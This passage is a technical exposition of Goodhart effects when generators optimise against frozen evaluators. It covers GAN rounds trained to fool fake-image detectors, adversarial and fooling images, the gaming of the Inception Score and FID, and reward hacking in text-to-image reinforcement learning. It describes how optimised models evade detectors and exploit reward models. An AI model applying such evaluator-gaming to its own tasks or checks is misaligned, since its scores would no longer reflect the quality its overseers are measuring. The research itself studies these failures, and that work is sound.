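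Round 0 uses ordinary GAN training. From round 1 onwards, every new generator starts from scratch and has to fool frozen classifiers from earlier rounds as well as its own discriminator. In round $i$ it minimises

$$-\log D(G(w)) \;-\; \varphi \sum_{j=0}^{i-1} \log C^{(j)}(G(w))$$

Here $w$ is the generator's random input and $C^{(j)}$ is a frozen classifier from round $j$. Like the discriminator $D$, each classifier returns the probability that an image is real. The constant $\varphi$ sets the weight of the classifier terms in the loss. Pathak and Dufour call this the "fool-all" loss because the sum includes one classifier from every earlier round. Their "memoryless" loss keeps only the most recent classifier, so the added term is $-\varphi \log C^{(i-1)}(G(w))$. The two losses are identical in round 1.

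The added term weakens as the generator succeeds. If $c$ is the classifier's raw score, with $C = 1/(1+e^{-c})$, the derivative of $-\varphi\log C$ with respect to $c$ is $-\varphi(1-C)$. The pressure to raise the score is close to $\varphi$ when the classifier is sure that an image is generated, and it fades towards zero once the classifier accepts the image. The discriminator's term behaves the same way without the factor $\varphi$. With $\varphi = 0.001$ and a discriminator that is undecided at $D=0.5$, the classifier's pressure on its raw score is at most a five-hundredth of the discriminator's. (The effect on the image also depends on how steeply each raw score varies with the pixels.)

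A generator that fools the classifier used in its loss may only have found errors specific to that classifier. Pathak and Dufour therefore test it on held-out classifiers trained on images from a separate set of generators. For example, one classifier might train on images from generators 1 to 15 of round 0, and another on images from generators 16 to 25. They would then train a round-1 generator against the first classifier and check whether the second still detects its images.

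The pools have to be fairly large because generators differ. A classifier trained on images from one face generator did not reliably recognise images from others, but training on several made it very accurate. Pathak and Dufour settled on 15 generators for faces and three for digits. Each face generator took about a week to train on eight graphics processors. With at least 25 generators per round, five rounds come to roughly 1,000 processor-weeks, so few groups could repeat the experiment in full.

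### Small generators of handwritten digits

The smaller experiment used a DCGAN, an early and simple convolutional GAN, to generate handwritten digits. Pathak and Dufour varied $\varphi$ from 0.00001 to 1,000,000 and rescaled the loss so that the discriminator's weight was $1/(1+\varphi)$ and the classifier's was $\varphi/(1+\varphi)$. The two weights are equal at $\varphi=1$, and at the top of the range the generator trains almost entirely against the frozen classifier.

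At larger values of $\varphi$, the generator learned to fool the classifier in its loss but not five held-out ones. Random samples still showed a variety of digits with $\varphi$ at 0.01 or 0.1, but from $\varphi=1$ they were near-identical strokes. This resembles the collapse that the algebra predicts for a generator facing a frozen network, but here the generator also exploited errors in its classifier that the held-out ones mostly did not share.

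Pathak and Dufour found the failure surprising. The DCGAN generators had such similar artifacts that a classifier trained on one generator recognised the others well, so removing those common artifacts should have fooled the held-out classifiers too. Perhaps the network was too small to draw digits without them and could exploit only flaws specific to the one classifier in its loss. The experiment does not test that explanation, but it clearly shows overoptimisation, since the score rose while the images became worse.

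### Faces

The larger experiment used StyleGAN2, a much more capable generator, on 256-by-256-pixel photographs of faces. Pathak and Dufour trained its classifiers with three standard image-recognition networks: ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and MobileNetV2. They passed both real and generated images through JPEG compression, which guards against the file-format problem that Chai and colleagues described.

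Here a weight of $\varphi = 0.001$ on the classifier term was enough. In ten runs with each kind of classifier, the generators learned early in training to fool the classifier in their loss, and training took no longer than usual. The success of such a small weight suggests that fooling the classifier makes the generator only slightly worse at fooling the discriminator. There seem to be many ways of drawing a face that the discriminator accepts about equally, and a small term in the loss is enough to move the generator from one to another.

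Image quality did not fall either. The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, stayed near 37 in every round. FID is itself a score from a fixed network, and Pathak and Dufour found a case where it disagreed with how realistic the images looked. Users of StyleGAN2 often make faces look more realistic by moving each internal code part of the way towards the average code, a method called truncation. Truncation also makes the faces less varied, and it worsened FID from about 37 to about 81. Pathak and Dufour also compared image quality by eye themselves, without a panel of human judges. They used truncated samples for that comparison, but untruncated ones for the classifiers and the FID of 37.

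### Five rounds of fooling and retraining

The main result covers five rounds, numbered 0 to 4, with ResNet-50 classifiers and the fool-all loss. Each entry in the table is the percentage of generated images that a classifier detects. The images come from ten generators that the classifier did not train on.

| Classifier trained in | Round 0 images | Round 1 images | Round 2 images | Round 3 images | Round 4 images |
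|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 0 | 99.3 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Round 1 | 0.0 | 99.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Round 2 | 0.1 | 73.4 | 95.7 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Round 3 | 0.4 | 86.8 | 18.4 | 93.1 | 1.8 |
| Round 4 | 0.7 | 71.3 | 51.0 | 6.8 | 85.8 |
| Mean FID of the images | 36.98 | 36.62 | 36.67 | 36.39 | 36.83 |

Round-0 classifiers detected 99.3 per cent of round-0 images but only 2.8 per cent of round-1 images. All the classifiers wrongly flagged at most 5 per cent of real photographs, so 2.8 per cent is within the range of false alarms. The round-1 generators had therefore fooled the round-0 classifiers. But new classifiers trained on round-1 images detected 99.6 per cent of them, because the generators had replaced one set of artifacts with another that was just as easy to detect.

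The same thing happened in each later round. Every new set of classifiers learned to detect the generators it faced. Every entry above the diagonal is 5.3 per cent or less, so generators kept fooling the classifiers from all earlier rounds.

More surprisingly, the first column shows that classifiers from rounds 1 to 4 detect almost none of the round-0 images, although these are ordinary StyleGAN2 faces that the round-0 classifiers detect almost perfectly. A round-1 classifier trains only on real photographs and round-1 images, neither of which has the round-0 artifacts, so the classifier never learns that those artifacts indicate a generated image. It learns to distinguish round-1 images from real photographs, which is much narrower than learning what a real photograph looks like.

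The remaining entries below the diagonal follow no obvious pattern. Round-2 classifiers detect 73 per cent of round-1 images, but round-4 classifiers detect only 7 per cent of round-3 images. Pathak and Dufour saw the same differences across repeated trials but do not explain them.

Detection of same-round images falls from 99.3 per cent to 85.8 per cent by the last round. Pathak and Dufour suggest that the generators began to differ more from one another, which would lower accuracy because the classifier is tested on images from generators it has not encountered. The decline could also mean that the generators were gradually running out of artifacts. Pathak and Dufour describe it only as a potential trend, and the spread across trials also grew, from 0.2 percentage points in round 0 to 11.2 in round 4. Training the last classifiers on more than 15 generators would help to show which explanation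 is right.

Pathak and Dufour were most surprised that new classifiers continued to recognise unfamiliar generators at all. The generators in a round start from different random weights and never share information, so each could have developed its own new artifacts, but they largely developed the same ones. Pathak and Dufour infer an "artifact preference", meaning that if the loss rules out one set of artifacts, generators of the same architecture tend to move to the same next set.

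The classifier could be responsible for some of this agreement. If all the generators in a round trained against the same frozen network, as the notation of the loss suggests, its errors would have pushed them all in the same direction. Training each generator against a different classifier would test this. The tests on unseen ResNet-50 classifiers, described below, suggest that using different classifiers might make little difference for that architecture, because ResNet-50 classifiers make very similar errors.

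In a supplementary experiment, Pathak and Dufour took a finished round-0 generator and continued training it with the classifier term added. A held-out round-0 classifier soon stopped detecting its images, and a held-out round-1 classifier, which had not detected them before, began to. The generator had replaced its original artifacts with those of a round-1 generator without restarting from random weights.

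### Oscillation under the memoryless loss

With the memoryless loss, the generators need to fool only the latest classifier, and they do, but classifiers from two rounds earlier readily detect their images. For example, round-2 generators fool round-1 classifiers but produce artifacts that round-0 classifiers recognise. The artifacts alternate between two sets, one for even-numbered rounds and one for odd.

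The Dirac-GAN gives a simple picture of why this might happen, though Pathak and Dufour do not make the comparison. In this picture, the real data are at 0, as before, and the round-0 generators are at a small positive number. A classifier trained to separate the two learns that larger numbers are fake. Round-1 generators move down in order to be classified as real and end up slightly below 0. The next classifier then learns that smaller numbers are fake, so generators trained against it alone move back up to where the round-0 classifier would classify them as fake. The picture also accounts for the first column of the table, because a positive number is well on the real side for a round-1 classifier.

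In one dimension, the fool-all loss would keep the generators between the two classifiers and therefore close to the data. The face generators were not confined in this way because images have many dimensions, which let them develop an artifact that none of the earlier classifiers had learned to detect. Keeping old classifiers prevents old artifacts from returning, much as a stored history of refined images does for an ordinary discriminator, but new artifacts can still appear.

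### Which other classifiers a generator fools

Pathak and Dufour also measured how well generators fool classifiers they were not trained against. For each architecture, they trained ten generators, each against a different classifier, and tested them on ten unseen classifiers of every architecture. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the percentage of generated images detected.

| Unseen classifier | Generator trained to fool ResNet-50 | Generator trained to fool Inception-v3 | Generator trained to fool MobileNetV2 |
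|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5 ± 2 | 74 ± 12 | 50 ± 39 |
| Inception-v3 | 51 ± 25 | 16 ± 26 | 53 ± 34 |
| MobileNetV2 | 31 ± 17 | 36 ± 16 | 41 ± 38 |

A generator trained to fool one ResNet-50 classifier fools practically all of them, and the same is nearly true of Inception-v3. The effect is weaker across architectures. ResNet-50 classifiers still detect 74 per cent of the images from a generator trained to fool Inception-v3, and an Inception network detects half the images from a generator trained to fool ResNet-50. The choice of held-out evaluator therefore considerably changes how detectable a generator appears. A ResNet-trained generator tested only on other ResNets would seem almost undetectable.

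The 41 per cent average for MobileNetV2 conceals large differences between groups of classifiers. Pathak and Dufour tested ten generators against the ten MobileNetV2 classifiers, numbered 0 to 9. A generator trained to fool any one of classifiers 0 to 5 also fooled the other five, which detected at most 22 per cent of its images. Classifiers 6 and 7 formed another group. Generators trained to fool either of them rarely fooled classifiers 0 to 5, which detected at least 98 per cent of the images.

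The relationship isn't always symmetric. Classifier 8 detected no more than 17 per cent of the images from generators trained to fool classifiers 0 to 5, but those classifiers detected 44 to 70 per cent of the images from the generator trained to fool classifier 8. This suggests that classifier 8 had learned only some of the artifacts that the other classifiers relied on. Removing all of those artifacts would also remove classifier 8's evidence, while removing only the ones classifier 8 used would leave the others with enough to detect many of the images.

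Pathak and Dufour attribute these patterns to capacity, roughly how much a network can learn. ResNet-50 has 23.5 million parameters, Inception-v3 has 21.8 million and MobileNetV2 has 2.3 million. They hypothesise that a large network learns most of the artifacts available to its architecture, so two copies rely on much the same ones, whereas two copies of a small network may each learn a different portion. As evidence, they report that generators trained against one to ten MobileNetV2 classifiers at once began to fool unseen MobileNetV2 classifiers as the number of classifiers used in training rose.

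The researchers recognise that capacity cannot be the whole explanation. If MobileNetV2 learned a subset of what ResNet-50 learned, a generator trained to fool ResNet-50 would also fool MobileNetV2, but MobileNetV2 classifiers still detected 31 per cent of such a generator's images. Capacity also doesn't explain why ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, which are almost the same size, rely on largely different artifacts. The hypothesis rests on a single small network that differs from the others in design as well as size. Training one architecture at several sizes would be a better test.

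### The results as a case of Goodhart's law

Pathak and Dufour present their work as a study of artifacts, so reading it as an example of Goodhart's law is an interpretation, and it depends on what the target is taken to be. The natural choice is images with no detectable artifact, which even a classifier trained specially to recognise them could identify no better than chance. The frozen classifier's score is a proxy for that target. The score improves almost to the maximum, while detection by a newly trained classifier rises from 99.3 to 99.6 per cent.

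The cause looks like what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart. Every image without round-0 artifacts in a round-0 classifier's training data was a real photograph, so the absence of those artifacts was a very good sign that an image was real. Training the generators then produced a new kind of image, which had no round-0 artifacts but had many others.

With faces, the target stopped improving but did not clearly get worse. This matches the weak form of the law, in which more optimisation is merely useless. Accuracy might not reveal a change in the number of artifacts, though, because a classifier that detects 99 per cent of images can hardly do better if the artifacts multiply, and it might do just as well if half of them disappeared. The round-1 faces could therefore have had somewhat fewer artifacts than the originals, or more, without visibly changing the accuracy in the table.

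Whether the result counts as a failure depends on the generator's purpose. If the designers had wanted only faces that would convince people, the near-constant FID would suggest that nothing had gone wrong. The new artifacts matter if the purpose is to match real photographs in every respect or to evade all future detectors.

### What the live discriminator contributes

The generator in these experiments is always trained with a discriminator as well as the frozen classifier. With faces, the discriminator supplies nearly all the training signal and penalises any loss of realism or variety that it can detect. The classifier only influences which of the acceptable images the generator produces. This is probably why StyleGAN2 did not collapse into a few outputs. The digit experiment shows what can happen as the discriminator's share of the loss shrinks, although a DCGAN differs from StyleGAN2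 in too many other ways for a strict comparison.

Still, the discriminator did not remove the new artifacts. It learns from a single, constantly changing generator, whereas Pathak and Dufour trained each classifier on a large collection of images from 15 finished generators until it stopped improving. Such a classifier can pick up regularities that a discriminator misses or forgets. The face results are therefore evidence that artifacts can move to new places even when part of the evaluation keeps learning, and they probably understate the effect of training against a frozen classifier alone.

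*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) deliberately uses the same arrangement to train a model that generates chords. The model receives a task reward plus $-\log(1-D)$ from a discriminator that is updated during training, so a chord sequence that earns a high task reward by an unrealistic shortcut scores poorly on the second term. The changing reward destabilises training, so the method needs a special schedule for updating the discriminator.

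### Detectors as a reward for realism

Later work has used fixed detectors to make images look better, without a live discriminator. In *RealGen*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) wanted to remove faults from text-to-image models' output, such as overly smooth skin and an oily sheen on faces. They used reinforcement learning to train an existing model, FLUX.1-dev, to score higher on two frozen detectors: Forensic-Chat, a vision-language model that checks for visible flaws, and OmniAID, a specialised network that detects traces in an image's noise and frequencies. A third score rewarded images for matching the prompt. Training lasted only about 230 steps and included a KL penalty. They also trained a language model to rewrite users' prompts to increase the same rewards.

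They then checked the images with a held-out detector, Effort, and with OpenAI's GPT-5. For the detectors, the table gives the average probability, in per cent, that an image is real.

| Measure | Used in training? | Original model | After detector training | With prompt rewriting too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic-Chat | Yes | 40.91 | 70.59 | 80.84 |
| OmniAID | Yes | 21.32 | 37.85 | 47.20 |
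| Effort | No | 14.85 | 31.71 | 38.35 |
| GPT-5's realism score | No | 43.03 | 92.79 | 96.73 |
| Comparisons with real photographs won, judged by GPT-5 | No | 12.61 | 43.41 | 50.15 |

The gains carried over to the held-out judges. Effort's score more than doubled, and after training GPT-5 chose the generated image over a real photograph about half the time. When Ye and colleagues instead trained the same model on either of two popular predictors of human preference, Effort's score fell below its starting point. They conclude that the model learned realism that generalises, rather than merely overfitting the two detectors.

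Pathak and Dufour's results suggest caution about that conclusion. Their round-1 faces also fooled held-out classifiers, often almost completely, but a classifier trained on the new images then detected nearly all of them. Like those held-out classifiers, Effort was trained on images from other generators. The main results in *RealGen* don't include a detector trained on the model's own output, which would show whether artifacts had disappeared or only changed. Effort itself still gave the images an average probability of being real well below 50 per cent.

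There is better reason to think that the pictures look more realistic, which was Ye and colleagues' aim. GPT-5 is a very different kind of judge from a specialised detector, and the scores it gave rose the most. But it is still a model used in place of human judges, and the main comparisons rely on it, with human evaluations left to the supplement. The prompt rewriter learned to add small imperfections and phrases such as "shot on iPhone", which could make an image more lifelike or just more like the snapshots that an automatic judge classifies as real.

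### Fooling a detector in order to improve it

The same procedure can serve the opposite purpose. Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Detectors Fail*, trained a generator to fool a frozen detector so that they could collect its mistakes and retrain it on them. Their method, PROBE, starts with the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 and adjusts a small set of added weights to minimise

$$-\log(1-p_{\text{fake}}) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{perc}}$$

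where $p_{\text{fake}}$ is the detector's probability that an image is generated. The second term measures how far the image has moved from the one that the original generator would have made from the same noise and prompt, using the features of another fixed network. It acts as an anchor, a job that the discriminator did in the GAN experiments.

The images depended heavily on this anchor. Cao and colleagues rated them with HPSv3, a learned predictor of human preference. The average score was 4.37 at $\lambda=1$, the setting they used, and 0.01 with no anchor. Without the anchor, the images lost visual quality and no longer matched their prompts, and a detector retrained on them was about three points less accurate. Strengthening the anchor to $\lambda=2$ raised the score to 4.88, but the retrained detector was two points worse than at $\lambda=1$, presumably because the generator had moved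 too little to expose the detector's errors.

Cao and colleagues retrained the detector on 20,000 of these images, mixed with real ones and the detector's original training data. Its average accuracy on seven benchmarks, which contain images from many generators, rose from 63.5 to 78.1 per cent. Extra data alone does not explain the gain, because on five of the benchmarks, ordinary images from the same generator raised the average from 62.9 to only 67.5 per cent, while PROBE's raised it to 76.0. The benchmarks were not entirely held out, since the researchers decided when to stop training by checking accuracy on all their datasets after each pass through the training data, but this seems unlikely to account for such a large difference between the two kinds of images.

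Cao and colleagues also tried repeating the cycle, as developers sometimes do with reward models. A second round against the retrained detector brought its accuracy to 79.4 per cent, and a third brought it to 80.1. They think later rounds mostly rediscover similar images. In Pathak and Dufour's face experiment, each round turned up new artifacts, but the two set-ups differ greatly. Pathak and Dufour trained new generators from scratch and tested classifiers on that round's images, while PROBE makes small changes to one generator, keeps it close to the original, and measures accuracy on images made by other generators.

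Cao and colleagues also report that different detectors lead the generator to similar images. In their plot, images made to fool three detectors overlapped heavily, and combining the three sets improved retraining by less than a point. These results may not contradict the finding that ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 rely on different artifacts, because the plot uses the features of one of the three detectors, a ResNet-50, and would not show differences that this network's features don't capture. The anchor may also have limited how far the images could diverge.

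The gains from PROBE held for most held-out generators, but not all. On images from BigGAN, an older GAN, the ResNet-50 detector scored 50.0 per cent before PROBE and 49.4 after it, no better than guessing. BigGAN's images have a grid-like pattern in their frequencies that the PROBE images lack, so the detector learned nothing about it from retraining on them. A larger detector, built on a network that had already learned general visual features, scored 80.2 per cent on BigGAN before retraining and 95.0 after it. The detector's starting knowledge thus made a large difference where the new training images gave no help. Cao and colleagues used no human judges, so the only evidence of how the images look to people comes from HPSv3 and the examples they display.

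## How optimisation finds the errors of a fixed image classifier

A generator can exploit a frozen classifier only with images that the generator can produce. Directly optimising an image's pixels removes that limit and makes it easier to see where the classifier's errors come from. An adversarial input, or adversarial example, is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong answer.

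### How small changes add up

The simplest classifier multiplies each input value by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$s(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i$$

Each $x_i$ is one colour value of one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose an optimiser may change each value by at most $\varepsilon$. To raise the score as far as possible, it adds $\varepsilon$ wherever the weight is positive and subtracts $\varepsilon$ wherever the weight is negative. Every change then pushes the score up, and the total increase is

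$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign. A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 values. If $m$ is 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ is 1/255, which is the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store, the score rises by about 5.9. If the score is the logarithm of the odds that the image belongs to some class, that is enough to take the probability from 5 to 95 per cent, although nobody could see the difference.

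Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, random changes typically move the score by only about 0.015. A classifier can therefore cope well with random noise and still fail when an optimiser chooses the changes. This difference widens as images get larger, because the effect of optimised changes on the score grows with $n$, while the effect of random changes grows only with $\sqrt{n}$.

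Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the same arithmetic explains adversarial examples in deep networks, which earlier researchers had put down to extreme nonlinearity. They first attacked a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent when each pixel could change by a quarter of the full range, which leaves the digits easy for people to read. For a deep network they replaced the weights with the gradient of the training loss $J$ with respect to the image, and took a single step:

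$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$$

A deep digit classifier got 89.4 per cent of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent.

Deep networks thus share the basic weakness, since many tiny changes can add up and the gradient finds them with little computation. The exact formula does not carry over, because the gradient of a deep network varies from one image to another. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation on networks that are exactly linear within small regions of the input space. An image and its adversarial version lay in different regions, whereas the explanation implies that they should usually share one. The network was also less linear along the adversarial direction than along a random one. These results count against the explanation, but the attack still works. An optimiser that recomputes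 the gradient after every small step needs only the local slope.

Deep networks also differ in that their weakness is not inevitable. As Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy point out, a linear classifier cannot be flat around each training example and still give different examples different scores. A deep network can represent such a function, but ordinary training does not look for one. (Training on adversarial examples does, with partial success.)

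### Images that look like nothing

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images from scratch instead of starting from real photographs. Their program mutated images at random, scored each with a frozen classifier and kept any image that got the highest score so far for one of the classes. It didn't use gradients. In one version, every pixel mutated separately, which produced images that resembled television static. In the other, a small network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which produced regular patterns.

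Against a classifier of handwritten digits, evolved images, both static and patterns, reached a median confidence of 99.99 per cent within 200 generations, though they looked nothing like digits. A classifier trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations the median was only 21.6 per cent, though 45 of the 1,000 classes had an image at 99 per cent or more. Patterns reached a median of 88.1 per cent in 5,000 generations. The median for real photographs that the network classified correctly was similar, at 86.7 per cent, so its confidence did not reveal the errors. Gradient ascent on the pixels also produced mostly unrecognisable images, with a confidence of 99.99 per cent.

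Many of the patterns make some sense once the reader knows the class. The "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "starfish" has orange on blue. The evolved images only had to contain the features that set a class apart from the other 999, and they often repeated those features. When the researchers deleted some of the copies, the classifier's confidence in many images fell slightly. The extra copies had therefore raised the score, even where they made the object less plausible.

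Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this happens because a classifier divides the whole space of possible images into classes, while its training examples occupy a tiny part of that space. An image can lie deep inside the region for "starfish" and still be far from every photograph of a starfish. A GAN's discriminator has the same problem in regions with neither real nor generated examples.

Several networks shared some of the errors. A second ImageNet classifier of the same design, trained from different random weights, gave 64 per cent of the patterned images the same label as the first. Both networks were at least 99 per cent confident for only 6 per cent of the images, so much of the optimisation had exploited flaws specific to one network. When the evaluator was the average of three networks of different designs, evolution still found images with an average confidence of at least 90 per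 cent for 231 classes after 4,000 generations.

Retraining the classifier with the fooling images as an extra class did not fix the problem for digits. By the fifteenth network, fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, yet evolution still found new ones with a median confidence of 99.15 per cent. For ImageNet, one round of retraining cut the median confidence from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent.

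Retraining fixed less of the ImageNet classifier's problem than the drop in confidence suggests. Nguyen and colleagues also tested the retrained classifier on 70 recognisable pictures that visitors to a website had bred with the same kind of pattern-making network, and it put 45 of them in the fooling class. It had learned to recognise a drawing method, much as Pathak and Dufour's later classifiers learned only the artifacts of the generators in their own round. The evolved images used to measure the drop in confidence came from that drawing method too, so the drop does not show how the classifier would perform against gradient ascent.

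### The Inception Score

Researchers have also used frozen classifiers to grade whole generators. The Inception Score is based on Inception-v3, a network that gives an image $x$ a probability $p(y\mid x)$ for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes $y$. Averaging these probabilities over all of a generator's images gives $p(y)$, and the score is

$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\Big)$$

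The score is high when the network classifies each image confidently and the images together cover many classes. Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, rewrite its logarithm as

$$\ln \mathrm{IS} = H(y) - H(y\mid x)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty about the class of a randomly chosen image. It is at most $\ln 1000$, when all the classes are equally common. The second is the average uncertainty that remains once the network has processed the image, and it cannot fall below zero. The score therefore cannot exceed 1,000. More generally, a generator whose images the network classified with certainty, spread evenly over $k$ classes, would score exactly $k$.

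The formula does not use real images, so it can give unrealistic output a high score even when the classifier is perfect. Barratt and Sharma give an example in which the data are single numbers from two overlapping classes, one centred on −1 and the other on 1. The best possible classifier becomes more confident as a number moves away from zero. The top-scoring generator therefore produces plus infinity half the time and minus infinity the other half, and it outscores the real data. This happens because the formula treats the classifier's confidence as a measure of realism, not because the classifier makes avoidable mistakes.

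Barratt and Sharma then showed how high the score could go in practice. They took images from a Wasserstein GAN trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They assigned each image one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes in turn, then repeatedly nudged every pixel in whichever direction raised the probability of that class. The altered images looked no more natural than the originals but scored 900.15. Real CIFAR-10 photographs score about 10 or 11, and the best published generators were then close to that. *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2017) had reported a leading score of 8.91. When Barratt and Sharma started from random pixels instead, the score reached 986.10.

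Nobody would submit such images as a serious result, but developers also optimise a score when they use it to decide when to stop training or which model to keep. Barratt and Sharma warn that this has the same kind of effect, though they expected it to be significant only if the field did it for a long time. Choosing among a few finished models is best-of-$n$ with a small $n$, so it optimises the score much less strongly than following a gradient does.

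Zhou and colleagues argue that the score on which they led mainly measures the variety of a generator's images, and that no reliable evidence links it to image quality. They also found that GANs collapsed more often when part of the loss came from a second classifier that was never trained on generated images. Giving that part less weight helped.

### FID and its blind spots

FID, unlike the Inception Score, does take real images into account. It uses the 2,048 numbers, or features, that Inception-v3 computes for an image just before the final classification. If $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ are the mean and covariance of these features over the real images, and $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ are the same for the generated images, then

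$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

With only one feature, FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations, so it is zero when both match. FID can therefore miss anything the features leave out, and any difference between two sets of images whose features have the same means and covariances.

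Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, altered images to make both scores better or worse. To make noise with a high Inception Score, they picked a random class for each image and took 100 gradient steps towards it. To make noise with a low FID, they adjusted each image until its features resembled those of a particular photograph. They also made tiny changes to real photographs that made both scores much worse. The table gives their results for ImageNet, with the altered images optimised separately for each score.

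| Images | Inception Score (higher is better) | FID from the photographs (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 250.74 | 0.00 |
| Photographs with each value changed by at most 0.01 | 2.88 | 7,929.01 |
| Optimised noise | 136.82 | 1.05 |

Optimised noise at CIFAR-10 resolution had an Inception Score of 94.87, compared with 11.54 for the real photographs. The noise also had a low FID, partly because, by design, each noise image copied the features of a photograph in the comparison set. This result still shows that two images can have almost identical features with nothing visible in common.

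Much weaker optimisation can also make FID misleading. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) lowered FID without changing any images or retraining a generator. They generated 250,000 images with a trained StyleGAN2, gave each a weight, and adjusted the weights to minimise FID. They then sampled 50,000 of the images in proportion to their weights. FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78 for faces and from 12.96 to 3.59 for pictures of places.

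The selected images looked much the same as before, although an improvement of that size should have been obvious. Visible artifacts were about as common in images with very high weights as in those with very low weights. The researchers also recomputed the distance with features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and found that it improved by only 4 per cent for the faces and 11 per cent for the places.

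Inception-v3 was trained on ImageNet, which has no class for people or faces, so its features for a portrait largely reflect objects such as seat belts, bow ties and mortarboards. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues mapped which parts of a portrait affected FID most and found that they were mostly outside the face. Selecting generated images so that such objects appear as often as in the real data lowers FID without improving the faces.

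The same distortion can happen by accident. Projected FastGAN trains its generator with a discriminator that uses features from another network trained on ImageNet. On faces, it achieved about the same FID as StyleGAN2, but its faces were visibly more distorted, and people in an earlier study had preferred StyleGAN2's. StyleGAN2 also scored better on the CLIP-based distance. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues think these features made the discriminator sensitive to ImageNet classes, so the generator learned to match real images in that respect.

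They still find FID useful for some purposes. In their experience, a high FID reliably indicates that training has failed, and small changes to a single system that lower its FID generally improve its images too. FID is misleading when used to compare very different systems.

### Training a generator to lower FID

Since FID comes from a differentiable network, a generator can also train on it directly. *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance* (2020) added it to a GAN's usual loss and lowered one model's FID from 22 to 11. Some pictures obviously improved, including one in which a headless dog gained a head.

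Estimating FID takes tens of thousands of images, far more than fit in one training step. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) solved this by keeping running statistics over many recent images and computing gradients only for the current batch. Starting from trained generators, they reached an FID of 0.72 on ImageNet. The real photographs in ImageNet's validation set score 1.68 against the same training set, so by this measure the generated images were more realistic than real ones, although people can still easily tell them apart.

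This is strong evidence that FID had stopped measuring realism at that level, but training on frozen features had also improved the generators a lot. Some of them normally refine an image over many steps and produce almost nothing usable in a single step, with an FID of around 300. Training against frozen features alone turned them into good one-step generators. When Yang and colleagues used features from networks newer than Inception, the images looked better still, even though their FID was worse.

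In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) continued this kind of training past the point where it helped. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, the Inception-based distance they were minimising fell by a further 29.4 per cent, while a held-out distance based on CLIP features rose by 8.5 per cent. They also froze a generator and optimised a single noise pattern to add to all its images. The noise was plainly visible, but adding it lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56. To address this, they added a feature network that keeps learning during training.

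FID can also rank models wrongly when nobody has trained on it. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) finds that a generator with an FID of 1.24 is worse than one with an FID of 1.48 on every other measure it uses. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) describes changes, such as using more refinement steps, that improve individual images but worsen FID. These disagreements may partly come from years of selecting models by FID, but they could equally come from the limits of the measure itself.

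### Text-to-image rewards

Developers now often train text-to-image models by reinforcement learning against fixed reward models. In their survey of this work, *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, Liu, He and Li (2026) report that late in training the reward often keeps rising while the images develop artifacts, oversaturated colours and a monotonous style.

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image generator Janus-Pro separately on three rewards to find out which faults each one causes. The first, HPS, is an earlier version of HPSv3, the preference score mentioned above. GDino uses an object detector to check that the things named in the prompt are present. ORM is a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether the image matches the prompt.

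HPS produced vivid backgrounds and unnaturally saturated colours, and the images matched their prompts less well. Its training curves began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. GDino and ORM produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects, and these images were less varied, less realistic and scored lower for beauty. All three rewards left structural faults such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

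Training on HPS and GDino together gave steadier, more moderate gains on both kinds of measure, but it did not eliminate the saturated colours or the structural faults. A combined reward can only penalise faults that at least one of its components detects, and a further test showed that these rewards mostly failed to detect malformed objects. The researchers collected 202 pairs of images, one clean and one with artifacts. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53 per cent of pairs, little better than chance. GDino and ORM each gave the two images equal scores in about 70 per cent of pairs.

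Hong and colleagues therefore added a fourth reward, ArtifactReward. They asked an existing vision-language model whether the image contained unrealistic artifacts, and used the model's probability of answering "no" as the score. An automatic procedure refined the wording of the prompt using about 200 labelled images. ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 80 per cent of pairs.

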